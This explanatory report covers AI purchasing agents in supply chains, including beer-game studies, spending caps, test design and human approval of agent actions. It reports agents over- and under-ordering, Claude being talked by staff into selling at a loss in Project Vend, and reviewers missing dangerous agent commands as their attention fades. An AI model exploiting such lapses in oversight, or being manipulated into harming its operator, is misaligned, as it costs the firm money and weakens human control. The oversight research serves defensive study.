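Repairing an agent means correcting a prompt, a limit or a link to another system. If only the supplier may do this, the depot has to rely on it, as the F-35 mechanic with a corroded panel did. For example, if a manufacturer starts selling filters in boxes of ten, an agent that counts single filters might order 40 boxes when the depot needs 40 filters. A buyer with the right to repair the agent can add a rule the same morning, instead of filing a request, waiting and perhaps paying a fee, as the squadrons did with ALIS.

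The right to test should let the buyer, or an outside firm it hires, run the agent on made-up orders and deliberately bad data in a separate copy of the system. The supplier will want to protect its software and may charge for the copy.

Giving the buyer the right to repair an agent makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake, because once the buyer has changed a prompt, the supplier can blame any bad order on that change. One solution is to keep the supplier's original version and rerun the disputed order on it several times, since a language model may not give the same answer twice. If the original makes the same mistake in most runs, the supplier is responsible. The right is also of little use unless the buyer employs someone who can make the repairs.

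#### Fees tied to the buyer's outcome

Suppliers can charge for each order an agent processes, which is easy to count but rewards many small orders. A buyer that wants parts on the shelf can tie part of the fee to the share of requests that the depot fills from stock. Suppose that share is 88% today and the depot needs 95%. If the buyer pays this part of the fee from 85%, the supplier earns it without improving anything, but if payment starts at 95%, the supplier may see no chance of earning it and either ignore it or raise its base price. A threshold that starts just above 88% and rises each year to 95% avoids both problems.

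Excluding some missed requests from the fill rate can let a supplier meet a good threshold without improving its service. For example, a depot fills 880 of 1,000 requests, or 88%. If the supplier shows that the buyer's late approvals caused 60 of the 120 misses, and the parties exclude those, the rate becomes 880 out of 940, or 93.6%. Each exclusion may be fair, but the rate has risen by more than five points although the depot has filled no more requests. The contract can cap the total adjustment, and both parties should record the raw rate next to the adjusted one.

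A supplier can also raise the rate by overstocking, much as Target's analysts found ways to improve their scores, so the fee should fall when the cost of stock rises. A supplier whose fee depends on outcomes will charge more, because it takes on risks it only partly controls. For a small contract, a fixed fee with a right to leave at short notice may be better. GAO's options for the F-35 included penalties, new thresholds and the removal of incentive fees.

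### When one supplier is the better choice

Relying on a single supplier has advantages. The buyer writes and tests one set of prompts and pays for one security approval. Responsibility is clearer too. If one company's agent forecasts demand and another's places the orders, each company can blame the other when 400 unwanted pumps arrive. Security may also be better, since every additional supplier needs access to stock records and gives attackers another way in.

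A long commitment may also persuade a supplier to invest. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin announced a ten-year framework for F-35 production and sustainment, with at least 850 jets for the US military. The framework is not yet a contract and needs approval from Congress. Both sides expect that predictable orders will let suppliers plan and invest in materials and factories (Satam, 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin Reach 10-Year Framework Agreement for 850 F-35s*). This argument is strong for parts such as canopies, because the capacity to make them serves few other customers. It is weaker for a language model that the provider sells to thousands of companies anyway, though it may apply to software written for one buyer's warehouses.

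Defense News reports that Pratt & Whitney, which makes the F-35's only engine, has met its sustainment targets since 2022, although all 123 new engines it delivered in 2024 were late. So a sole supplier can do the job well, at least for upkeep. But a buyer with no alternative is vulnerable if the supplier falls short, raises its price or has to leave.

Relying on one supplier of AI agents is reasonable if rivals sell something similar, the buyer has tested exporting its data, and staff could place orders by hand for as long as a change would take. If any of these is missing, the buyer should compare the cost of a second supplier with the cost of a forced change. For example, if keeping a second agent ready costs $40,000 a year and would avoid the whole $600,000 cost of an emergency change, it pays for itself when the chance of losing the first supplier is above about 7% a year.

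The second agent has to do some real work, or its links and prompts will go out of date. The depot with 1,000 orders a day could give it 50, chosen at random so that staff can compare the two agents fairly. An armed force should get the second system's security approval first, because that is likely to take the longest.

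## Testing ordering agents together and capping their orders

A depot with accurate records, a full dependency map and a fair contract can still end up with far too many filters, because every order it places becomes demand for its supplier. If an agent also places the supplier's orders, the two agents react to each other's decisions, often weeks late, and testing either one alone would not show how they interact. Researchers have therefore had groups of agents run simulated supply chains, mostly in a classroom exercise called the beer game.

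### The beer game

The beer game dates from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain, and the factory decides how many to produce. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. In a typical version, an order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a firm 0.50 a week, and each case it owes a customer costs 1.00. The players try to keep the chain's total cost low.

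In the beer game, customers usually buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. This one change is enough to upset the whole chain. Suppose it leaves the wholesaler 12 cases short. The player orders 12 extra, which take three weeks to arrive. If the player considers only the shortage and orders 12 extra again in each of the next two weeks, 36 cases arrive to fill a gap of 12. The distributor sees its orders jump and overorders on a larger scale, so the swings grow from the retailer up to the factory. This is the bullwhip effect. John Sterman showed in 1989 that players cause it largely by overlooking beer they have ordered but not yet received.

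### Sensible forecasts also amplify orders

The bullwhip effect does not require panic. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, analysed a firm that orders by a reasonable formula. It forecasts demand as the average of the last *p* periods. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on their way, up to the demand it expects over the delivery time *L*. If demand in one period is independent of demand in the others, the variance of the firm's orders (their average squared distance from the mean) is at least this multiple of the variance of demand:

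1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

Suppose the delivery time is 4 weeks, the firm averages demand over 10 weeks, and customers buy 10 units more than usual in one week. The average rises by 1, so the firm raises its stock target by 4. It orders 14 more units than usual, 10 to replace the extra units sold and 4 to reach the new target. Ten weeks later, that busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and the firm orders 4 fewer units than usual. Each order is 1.4 times the latest demand, minus 0.4 times the demand of the week that dropped out. The variance of orders is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12 times that of demand, which matches the formula (1 + 0.8 + 0.32). The formula gives a minimum because a firm that also adjusts its safety stock adds further swings.

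If the supplier forecasts in the same way from the orders it receives, the multiple after two stages is at least 2.12 × 2.12, or about 4.5. Averaging over 20 weeks would cut the multiple to about 2.2, but both firms would then respond more slowly to a lasting change. Chen and colleagues also showed that telling the supplier what customers actually buy reduces the effect but does not remove it. In this example, the multiple would fall from 4.5 to 3.9.

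Some of the order swings in any test of AI agents come from delays and forecasts, and would appear even if a formula placed the orders. Researchers need to run a formula on the same demand to see how much the agents add to the swings.

### Thirty runs of the same game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of agents in the beer game, reported in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. They gave each of the four roles to a separate agent running on the same language model, and compared the agents' costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech.

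The paper's main result is that agents cut the supply chain's cost by up to 80%. This result comes from a small open model with a budget cap and shared figures on customer demand. The model is listed as Qwen2.5 3B in the results table and as Qwen-3 4B in the text. Its average cost over 20 weeks was 652, lower than that of any of the 11 student teams.

Seven of the 11 student teams did better than GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI, when it worked without any help. Its average cost was 2,142, while the median team's cost was 1,735. The student average was 3,207, which put GPT-5 mini a third below it, but four teams with very high costs had pulled that average up. The researchers had also left out a twelfth team, whose cost was 208,920.

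Long and colleagues then played a 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, keeping the demand and the instructions identical.

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The worst run with GPT-5 mini cost 2.2 times the average. A company that tested the model only once could have gotten that result, or one well below the average, and would have learned little from either.

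#### Agent bullwhip

The team's name for this instability is agent bullwhip. Let *q*(*k*, *t*, *r*) be the order that firm *k* places in week *t* of run *r*, counting firms upwards from the retailer. The variance of that order across the runs is

*σ*²(*k*, *t*) = Var*ᵣ* [*q*(*k*, *t*, *r*)]

Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance increases up the chain, so that *σ*²(*k*, *t*) > *σ*²(*k* − 1, *t*), or over time, so that *σ*²(*k*, *t* + 1) > *σ*²(*k*, *t*).

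Suppose the retailer orders 8, 8, 9 and 7 cases in week 15 of four identical games, and the factory produces 0, 8, 20 and 4. Both average 8, but the variance is 0.5 for the retailer and 56 for the factory. Agent bullwhip is this increase in variance across repeated games in the same week, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect is an increase across the weeks of one game. A fixed formula would produce no agent bullwhip, because it always gives the same order for the same demand.

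With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs. The wholesaler's orders differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. These differences grew over the weeks. The same pattern appeared when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand cannot have caused it.

The team also modelled how small slips build up. Suppose an agent sets its target 5 cases too high one week for no good reason. It orders 5 too many that week and 5 too few the next to correct itself, and the suppliers react to both orders. If the agents at all four firms make independent slips of the same typical size, the variance of the factory's orders is at least eight times the variance of one firm's slips, even when forecasts are smooth enough to cause almost no amplification.

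### Voting, caps and further training

A usual remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. Long and colleagues did this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, and the runs still differed widely. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

They attribute this to the model having no stable rule for ordering, so more answers repeat the same faulty reasoning. If a wholesaler is 12 cases short and has 12 on the way, it needs no extra beer. A model that overlooks the cases in transit will order 12 more in most of its 100 answers, and the vote will select that mistaken order. This explains why orders are bad better than it explains why they differ, because votes of 100 answers each on the same situation should agree fairly often. Some differences probably remain after the vote, and the chain then enlarges them, as the team's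 model predicts for any remaining noise.

#### What a budget cap achieved

Capping each agent's orders at a fixed budget worked much better. In the 20-week games, average costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for the older GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for the small Qwen model, which was already doing well.

In the 25-week games, the team limited each firm's spending to twice the total customer demand, which would be 368 cases. With Qwen-3 4B, the cap reduced the average cost by 22% and the cost of the worst of 30 runs by 45%. The standard deviation of cost fell from 26% of the average to 12%. The cap mainly removed extreme orders, which do the most damage further up the supply chain.

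These figures are probably optimistic for a real company, because the researchers knew the total demand when they set the cap, and a company has to forecast it. A cap on total spending also doesn't stop an agent from spending everything in one week.

For the depot that issues 4 filters a day, a cap on stock would be safer than one on spending. The agent reorders 40 filters when stock falls to 50, so the filters on the shelf and on order normally total at most 90. A guardrail, meaning a fixed rule outside the model, could block any order that takes this total above 120. Without it, an agent that mistakenly ordered 40 filters a day for ten days would buy 400, or 100 days' supply. The guardrail would keep the total on the shelf and on order to 30 days' supply, provided the depot's records were right. Counting units would also limit orders for parts listed at one cent, which a spending cap would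 barely restrict.

The cap will sometimes block a good order. If real demand doubled to 8 filters a day, the depot would need 80 to cover the ten-day delivery time, plus a safety stock of perhaps 20. It should reorder at 100, and an order of 40 would take the total to 140. A blocked order should therefore go to a person, who can check whether demand has really changed.

#### Training the model for the job

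Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B further on simulated games with random demand. In each round, they ran a group of games, compared the costs, and made the model more likely to repeat decisions that had turned out better than the group's average. They trained one model on all four roles, then used a separate copy to run each firm.

In the standard game, the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the highest cost in 30 runs fell from 2,847 to 1,353. No firm ordered 100 or more cases in any week. Adding the budget cap brought only a small further gain.

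When the team trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The successful version also scored each decision by the deciding firm's later costs, so sharing one model across the roles probably made the difference. Sharing a model is a problem for real supply chains because independent firms rarely pool their cost records. Buyers also cannot train a closed model such as GPT-5 mini this way, so the cap is the practical choice for them.

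#### Information and wording

When the team told every agent the current week's customer demand, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of the swings helped GPT-4o mini greatly, but stronger models did worse than with the current figure alone.

Small changes in wording mattered too. Replacing "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. The paper calls the effect on more advanced models negligible, but its results table shows GPT-5 mini's costs rising by 22% and the small Qwen model's by 70%. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with different attitudes to risk. Swings were largest when the agents put avoiding shortages first and smallest when they balanced shortages against stock. A purchasing manager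 who adds "never run out" to a prompt may therefore make the supply chain less stable.

### The same demand, a different result

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models in a chain of retailer, distributor, factory and supplier. Each firm had limited cash and could order at most one truckload of 60 units at a time, and an order normally took three periods to arrive. Customers bought about 12 units per period, give or take 3. In half of the games, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods.

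The agents' orders varied far more than customer demand. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand, and the supplier's was 13 to 179 times. If customers were equally likely to buy any number from 9 to 15 units, a ratio of 100 would mean that orders typically differed from their average by about 20 units, even though average demand was only 12. The agents largely caused this by ordering in batches. GPT-6 Luna's retailer, for example, ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0, although larger orders saved it nothing.

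A textbook formula, which ordered up to a target based on a smoothed forecast, also amplified demand about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the supplier. A second formula, which copied each incoming order exactly, kept the ratio near 1. Both formulas met all customer demand in every condition, so a chain can have a high ratio and still serve customers well. But the chains run by agents finished with less money than those run by formulas in five of the six combinations of model and condition.

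Amar then ran the games again with the same seeds, the numbers that fix the simulated demand, so the customers behaved identically both times. With GPT-6 Luna and the fire, the supplier's ratio went from 8.0 to 134.2 under one seed, and the factory's went from 6.9 to 113.4 under another. With only three seeds, the estimated effect of the fire on the factory's swings changed from almost none in the first set of runs to about a sixfold increase in the second.

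#### Failed calls that looked like decisions

Some of the original data were also wrong. A call to a model sometimes fails because the provider limits the number of requests, or because the model uses up its allowed output before it answers. In the first set of runs, 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 calls failed, as did 8 of Luna's. The software recorded each failure as an order of zero and as a broken rule, so the swings looked larger than they were and the agents appeared to break the rules more often than they did.

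After Amar raised the output limit and slowed the requests, 7 calls failed for DeepSeek and 1 for Luna. Amar had first blamed failed calls for Luna's odd results, but no calls failed in the games with the fire in either set, so the instability in those games came from the model.

If calls fail at random at a rate of 8 in 288, a 25-week game in which four agents make 100 decisions has a 94% chance of at least one failure. In a real warehouse, a missed order that looks like a decision to buy nothing could go unnoticed until the shelf is empty.

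### Agents that over-react to warnings

In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested stronger, more recent models. Their supply chain ran from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11 the agents read that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15 an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The port then either closed on days 17 to 19 or stayed open.

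Customers buy 4 units a day on average, so the importer loses about 12 units of supply in a three-day port closure. If the chance of a closure is 50%, the expected loss is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units. A simple benchmark therefore raises the importer's target stock by 6 units and leaves the other targets unchanged, because only the importer buys through the port.

| Model | Extra units ordered, as a multiple of the benchmark | Cost in normal weather compared with an ordering formula | Change in average cost caused by warnings |
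|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 to 1.1 | +4% | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 to 2.3 | +16% | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 to 3.9 | +44% | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 to 2.7 | +77% | +169 |

The warnings raised the average cost by about 3% for Terra, 4% for Sol, 7% for Opus and 16% for Sonnet. Chance could explain the increase for Terra and Sol, but Opus and Sonnet did worse on all ten demand histories. Even when the port did close, none of the four chains benefited from the warning on average. A warning is worth little in this chain, since the best response the researchers found, an importer's buffer of half the expected loss, saved only about 1%.

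The retailers and wholesalers run by Sol, Opus and Sonnet also ordered extra, which did no good because they do not buy through the port. Their orders ran down the importer's stock just before its supply stopped. Sonnet's wholesaler kept ordering during the closure, and the importer's backlog tripled. Joo and colleagues estimated that Sonnet's importer and wholesaler gave goods in transit at most 27% of the weight they gave stock on hand, compared with 34% for the people in Sterman's experiment. For the other three models, the figure was 47% to 90%.

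False alarms caused between 44% and 90% of the losses. Orders take four days to arrive in this game, so only those placed on days 11 and 12 could arrive before the closure. By the time the update came, the agents had bought most of the extra stock and could not cancel those orders.

The researchers ran all four models at low reasoning effort, with one wording of the instructions. More reasoning might reduce the losses. Giving each agent a single figure for its stock, plus goods on the way and minus goods it still owes, might also help, since the agents had to calculate this themselves.

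### Why agents can look steadier than people

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results, because its agents' orders varied less than people's. The study compared the orders of DeepSeek and GPT models in the beer game with those of human players at two American universities. Without shared information, the average order variance was 29 to 58 for the agents, and 1,148 and 8,434 for the two human groups.

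A few erratic players account for most of that gap. The medians were 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for the people, so a typical agent was only somewhat steadier than a typical person. The agents' order variance still increased by 74% to 82% up the chain, even though they had information about how customer demand varied.

The student teams in the first study also varied more than the agents. The standard deviation of their costs works out at about 90% of the average, even without the excluded team, against 26% to 52% for the models. But the human figure reflects differences between teams, while the 30 runs show how much a single model varies. A company does not hire a random team of planners each month, so the spread between teams overstates how erratic its own staff would be. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine operations research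 experiments with older models, which often reproduced the typical human bias but not the spread of human answers. Low variance compared with people may therefore mean only that copies of one model resemble each other.

The four studies also gave the agents different tasks and measured different things.

| Study | Models | Customer demand | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen-3 4B | Jumps from 4 to 8 a week | The same game, repeated |
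| Amar | Three small models from 2026 | About 12 per period, with small changes | Orders against customer demand, then a rerun |
| Joo and colleagues | Four stronger models from 2026 | Random from 0 to 8, known to the agents | Cost with and without warnings |
| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 and R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | Random from 0 to 8, known to the agents | Agents against people |

Demand explains part of the difference. An agent told that demand averages 4 has less reason to react to one busy day than an agent given no explanation when sales double. In Amar's game, customer demand hardly varied, so even moderate swings in orders produced high ratios. The models matter as well. In the typhoon study, the bullwhip ratio in normal weather was below 1 for every model at every firm, meaning orders varied less than demand, but the models' chains still cost 4% to 77% more than chains run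 by the formula. A company that measured only the bullwhip ratio would have approved all four models despite the extra cost.

Jiang and colleagues also found that when they put a stronger model in charge of one upstream firm and left the others unchanged, that firm's costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose. Sharing stock information removed the problem.

### What is known about the strongest models

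Simulations with small models can show how a supply chain fails, since delays and forgotten deliveries would affect any decision-maker. They are a poor guide to how often a current frontier model would fail, because models have been improving quickly at this task. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, for example, cut the cost of the beer game by 70%. Of the chain tests, the typhoon study comes closest to using a frontier model.

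The best evidence on the strongest models comes from a test with one buyer. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested 16 models in 859 runs, with each model buying produce for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. A fixed buying rule made an average profit of $6,412. Only three models beat it on average, and none did so in every run. GPT-6 Astra made the most, at $7,749, narrowly ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and about $470 ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. A script based on experienced buyers' practices made $10,795.

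These agents ordered too little, the opposite fault from the typhoon agents. In a detailed check of nine models, all bought 5% to 42% less by weight than the fixed rule. In 107 of the 136 cases where they wrote down a demand forecast, they stocked less than 60% of it. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days, kept ordering too little, and ran out on nine of the next ten days. As with the depot's filters, the records did not show the missed sales. A cap on large orders does not prevent this, so a company also needs an alert for orders that are too small.

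The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an agent played the retailer in a beer game where formulas ran the other firms. With DeepSeek-V3, the cost varied nearly threefold across nine ways of organising the agent's reasoning. Letting several copies of the agent discuss each order gave the lowest cost with DeepSeek-V3 and the highest with GPT-4.1.

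An agent may do better by correcting a formula than by replacing it. *SabreAgent* (2026) gives benchmark scores for three small models that either chose each order themselves or revised a formula's recommendation. Revising raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.49 to 0.54 and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 0.46 to 0.51, but barely changed GPT-5 Mini's. A case in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) shows how revising can help. The formula recommended buying no more of a clothing item because it counted 936 units as on their way. Several shipments were long overdue, so the model treated them as lost, put the usable stock at 390 and ordered 210.

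Live trials are rare and small. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage the stock and set the prices of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The trial covered only one shop, the failure was in pricing, and the model is now well out of date. There seems to be no published trial in which agents ordered real goods for several linked firms, so a company has to run its own test.

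### A test before agents place orders

The test should simulate every stage of the supply chain that the agents' orders reach, using the company's own delivery times and several years of its sales data. The agents should have the same instructions, software links and caps that they will have in live use. A company seldom knows how its suppliers order, so it should run several versions of the test, simulating the suppliers with a formula, another agent and a pattern that mimics slow human ordering.

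Staff should test a simple ordering formula on the same demand as the agents. They should set up the formula with older data and compare it with the agents on later data, since a formula tuned on the test period would look better than it is. If the agents cost more than the formula, the company can let the formula place the orders and use the agents to flag exceptions, such as lost shipments.

Five or six runs are not enough. If one run in 30 goes badly wrong, five runs would miss it 84% of the time, and 100 runs would miss it about 3% of the time. Staff could run the agents through ten demand histories ten times each to see how much of the variation comes from demand and how much from the agents. With four firms and 25 weeks per run, that takes 10,000 decisions. Amar's pilot cost under $1 for at least 864 decisions, so this test would cost about $12 with small models. Even at a hundred times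 that price, it would cost less than many bad orders.

The test report should give the average cost, the worst run and the share of demand that the chain met, not just the size of the order swings. Before the test, managers should write down the largest loss they could accept. If none of 100 runs exceeds that loss, the true chance that a run will exceed it could still be as high as 3%.

Staff should count failed calls separately and record the cause of each. They also have to decide what order to use when a call fails, and the formula's order for that day is better than a zero. Answers that break the rules need their own count because they require a different fix. In the beer game, some models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4, broke basic ordering rules more than a quarter of the time.

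Normal weeks alone would have hidden most of the losses in the typhoon study, so the test should include disturbances.

| Disturbance | What to watch |
|---|---|
| Demand doubles and stays high | Whether the agents count goods on the way, and whether the cap blocks good orders |
| A supplier stops for two weeks | How long orders keep swinging after it restarts |
| A warning comes true | Whether only the firms that need extra stock buy it |
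| A warning proves false | How much surplus stock remains, and for how long |
| A shipment disappears | Whether the agents stop counting it |
| A shelf stays empty | Whether the agents take missing sales for low demand |

False warnings should be as common in the test as they are in practice. If warnings of a 30% risk are accurate, seven in ten should be followed by no disruption. Staff can use the typhoon benchmark to judge an agent's response. For the depot, a 30% chance of a ten-day closure at four filters a day means an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 × 4 = 12 filters, so an agent that buys 50 extra is over-reacting.

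Staff should run every case with and without the cap. A cap that never blocks an order in the test may be too loose to help, and one that often blocks good orders in the doubled-demand case is too tight. Staff should repeat the whole test whenever the model or its instructions change, since changing either one changed costs in the beer game. They should also repeat it when a new firm joins the chain, because the earlier test did not include that firm's orders.

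## Deciding what agents may do alone and who may overrule them

A cap like the one on filter orders limits the damage from a bad order, but managers still have to decide whether the agent may order without asking. They have to decide this for each kind of action, because the same agent may also be able to edit a supplier's record or send a truck to another depot. Requiring people to approve every action takes a great deal of staff time, and recent experiments suggest that people who approve AI output in bulk miss many of its errors.

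### Sorting actions by the damage a mistake would do

Staff can sort actions by what a mistake would cost, whether they could undo it, how much harm a delay would do, and whether the action affects anyone outside the firm. The price of the action itself is a poor guide. For example, changing a part's unit of sale in the database costs nothing, but a mistake there makes every later order for that part wrong.

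The answers place each action in one of four classes. In the two with the least autonomy, the agent only *advises* or *acts after approval*. Advice suits rare, costly decisions, because the person who makes them has time to think and is clearly responsible. In November 2026 GrubMarket, an American food supplier, introduced an agent that acts after approval. It drafts distributors' purchase orders from supplier documents, and staff can review each draft, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors' Purchase Orders* (2026). This saves typing but still takes a person's time on every order.

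The highest degree has two forms. An agent that *acts within limits* proceeds without approval inside fixed bounds and passes everything else to a person, so people see only the unusual cases. An agent that *acts alone* has no bounds except its access rights. This is reasonable for tasks such as reminding a supplier about a late delivery, where the worst mistake is an unnecessary e-mail.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Can staff undo it? | Harm from a day's delay | Who else it affects | Class |
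|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder a cheap item | Low | Yes, by returning or using the stock | Low | One supplier | Act within limits |
| Switch supplier | High | Slowly | Low | Both suppliers | Advise |
| Release a safety-critical part | Possibly a life | Not after an accident | High if a vehicle is waiting | Everyone on board | Advise |
| Reroute a shipment | Medium | Only until the goods leave | High | Carrier, customer, customs | Act within limits |
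| Change master data | Small at first, then growing | The entry, but not the orders based on it | Low | Suppliers, through later orders | Act after approval |

None of the five should be left to agents alone. Switching supplier is the clearest case, because the decision takes weeks and waiting a day for a signature adds little delay. Moving one order between two suppliers the firm has already approved is a smaller action, and an agent could do it within limits.

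Releasing a safety-critical part is harder because delay and error can both do serious harm. The agent can do the slow work, such as collecting the part's history and calculating its remaining hours. A qualified inspector then examines the part and signs the release. The agent could also put a suspect part on hold by itself, because staff can lift a hold. But someone has to review the holds quickly, or they will pile up as they did with ALIS.

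Sensible limits on rerouting might be approved carriers only, no new countries and no more than $300 in extra cost. The limit on new countries might have triggered human review of the F-35 parts before they ended up in Hong Kong. Changes to master data, the standing entries that transactions rely on, such as part numbers and dimensions, need human approval because a wrong entry keeps causing damage until someone notices it.

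An agent limited to $10,000 an order could still place 50 orders of $9,900 in a day and spend $495,000, so staff should also cap its total spending per item, per supplier and per day.

### What it costs to approve everything

Suppose a company's agents make 3,000 proposals a day and a planner needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 100 hours. Ten planners working eight hours each have 80 hours, even if they do nothing else, so 600 proposals would go unchecked every day.

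If the 600 proposals wait, the queue grows every day. After ten working days it holds 6,000 proposals, and a new one waits two and a half days. At the filter depot, that wait uses up the entire safety stock before the order goes out. The depot could compensate by raising its reorder point, but then it would have to pay to hold more stock.

If planners wave the 600 through instead, nobody has checked them. If 2% of all proposals are wrong, 12 bad ones a day go out unread. Planners could also hurry and give each proposal 96 seconds. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the constraint as a formula, in which careful review is possible only if

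*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* the time needed to review one properly and *C* the reviewers' available time. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Reviewers' time tends to be shortest during disruptions, when they need it most. A port closure, for example, leads agents to make more proposals than usual, and stranger ones. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of reviewers with a queue, predicts that they will check fewer outputs in such periods because every minute spent on one delays all the others.

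Review also has to save more than it costs. If a planner costs $45 an hour, a two-minute check costs $1.50. If 2% of proposals are wrong and planners catch half of those, they catch one error per 100 proposals, at a cost of $150. Even ignoring the delay, checking is therefore worthwhile only where a mistake would cost more than $150. By that measure, planners should check orders for aircraft canopies but not orders for filters, if the depot can return a duplicate for $60.

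Now suppose 2,500 of the 3,000 proposals are cheap reorders within limits, and the agent places them itself. The planners can spend six minutes on each of the other 500, which takes 50 hours. Checking a random 100 of the automatic orders just as carefully takes another 10 hours, leaving 20 for other work. About 50 of the automatic orders will be wrong, and at $60 each, these errors cost $3,000 a day. Checking all 2,500 would cost $3,750 and catch only some of the errors.

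Agents also differ in how much review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's. On 3,000 proposals a day, that gap would mean 288 extra checks, more than a full day's work for one planner. A buyer comparing agents should ask what share of each agent's output needs review, as well as how accurate it is.

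### How well people catch errors

The largest recent experiment on human approval of agents' actions involved software commands, not purchase orders. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professionals reviewed the actions of the company's programming agent one by one. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A supply chain planner who spent two minutes on each proposal would reach the fiftieth in an hour and 40 minutes.

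Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a mistake could not harm their own projects, so a buyer spending the firm's money may be more careful. But if planners caught only 13.6% of bad proposals, checking would be worthwhile only for mistakes that cost more than about $550, rather than $150.

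In the company's data, ordinary users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a plan gives people more to disagree with. Still, a planner would probably think harder about one weekly plan for a supplier than about 60 separate orders, so asking planners to approve plans instead of individual orders may work better.

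In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that are harder to see. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a fault that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, yet they resolved 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the fault and 5.8 when they did not, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing it.

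Their vigilance also faded quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults right after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but an employer can run a similar check at little cost by planting a few bad proposals each week, blocking them from going out, and recording how many the planners stop.

A clearer display of an agent's work does not necessarily make the people overseeing it more accurate. In a trial reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that held two, and the participant believed the log. The team then designed a clearer display. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed one. An approval screen for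 orders should therefore show the evidence, such as the last physical count and the orders already on their way, next to the agent's summary.

Some assistance does help reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check court filings against a list of legal requirements. It raised their accuracy by 6% and cut their review time by more than 25%. The same saving would cut the planners' 100 hours to 75, which they have available. But whether 40 filters is the right order is less clear-cut than whether a filing meets a listed requirement.

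When people have time to think, they also do more than catch errors. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* compared ways of sharing ordering decisions between people and AI in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. The AI system scored 0.482 by itself and 0.534 when a person read its advice and made each decision. When the AI decided and the person gave general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, no better than with nobody involved. Each participant managed one product at a time, a much lighter load than 300 proposals a day. The result supports having people make the important decisions and not asking them to skim the rest.

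### Losses from permissions the agents already had

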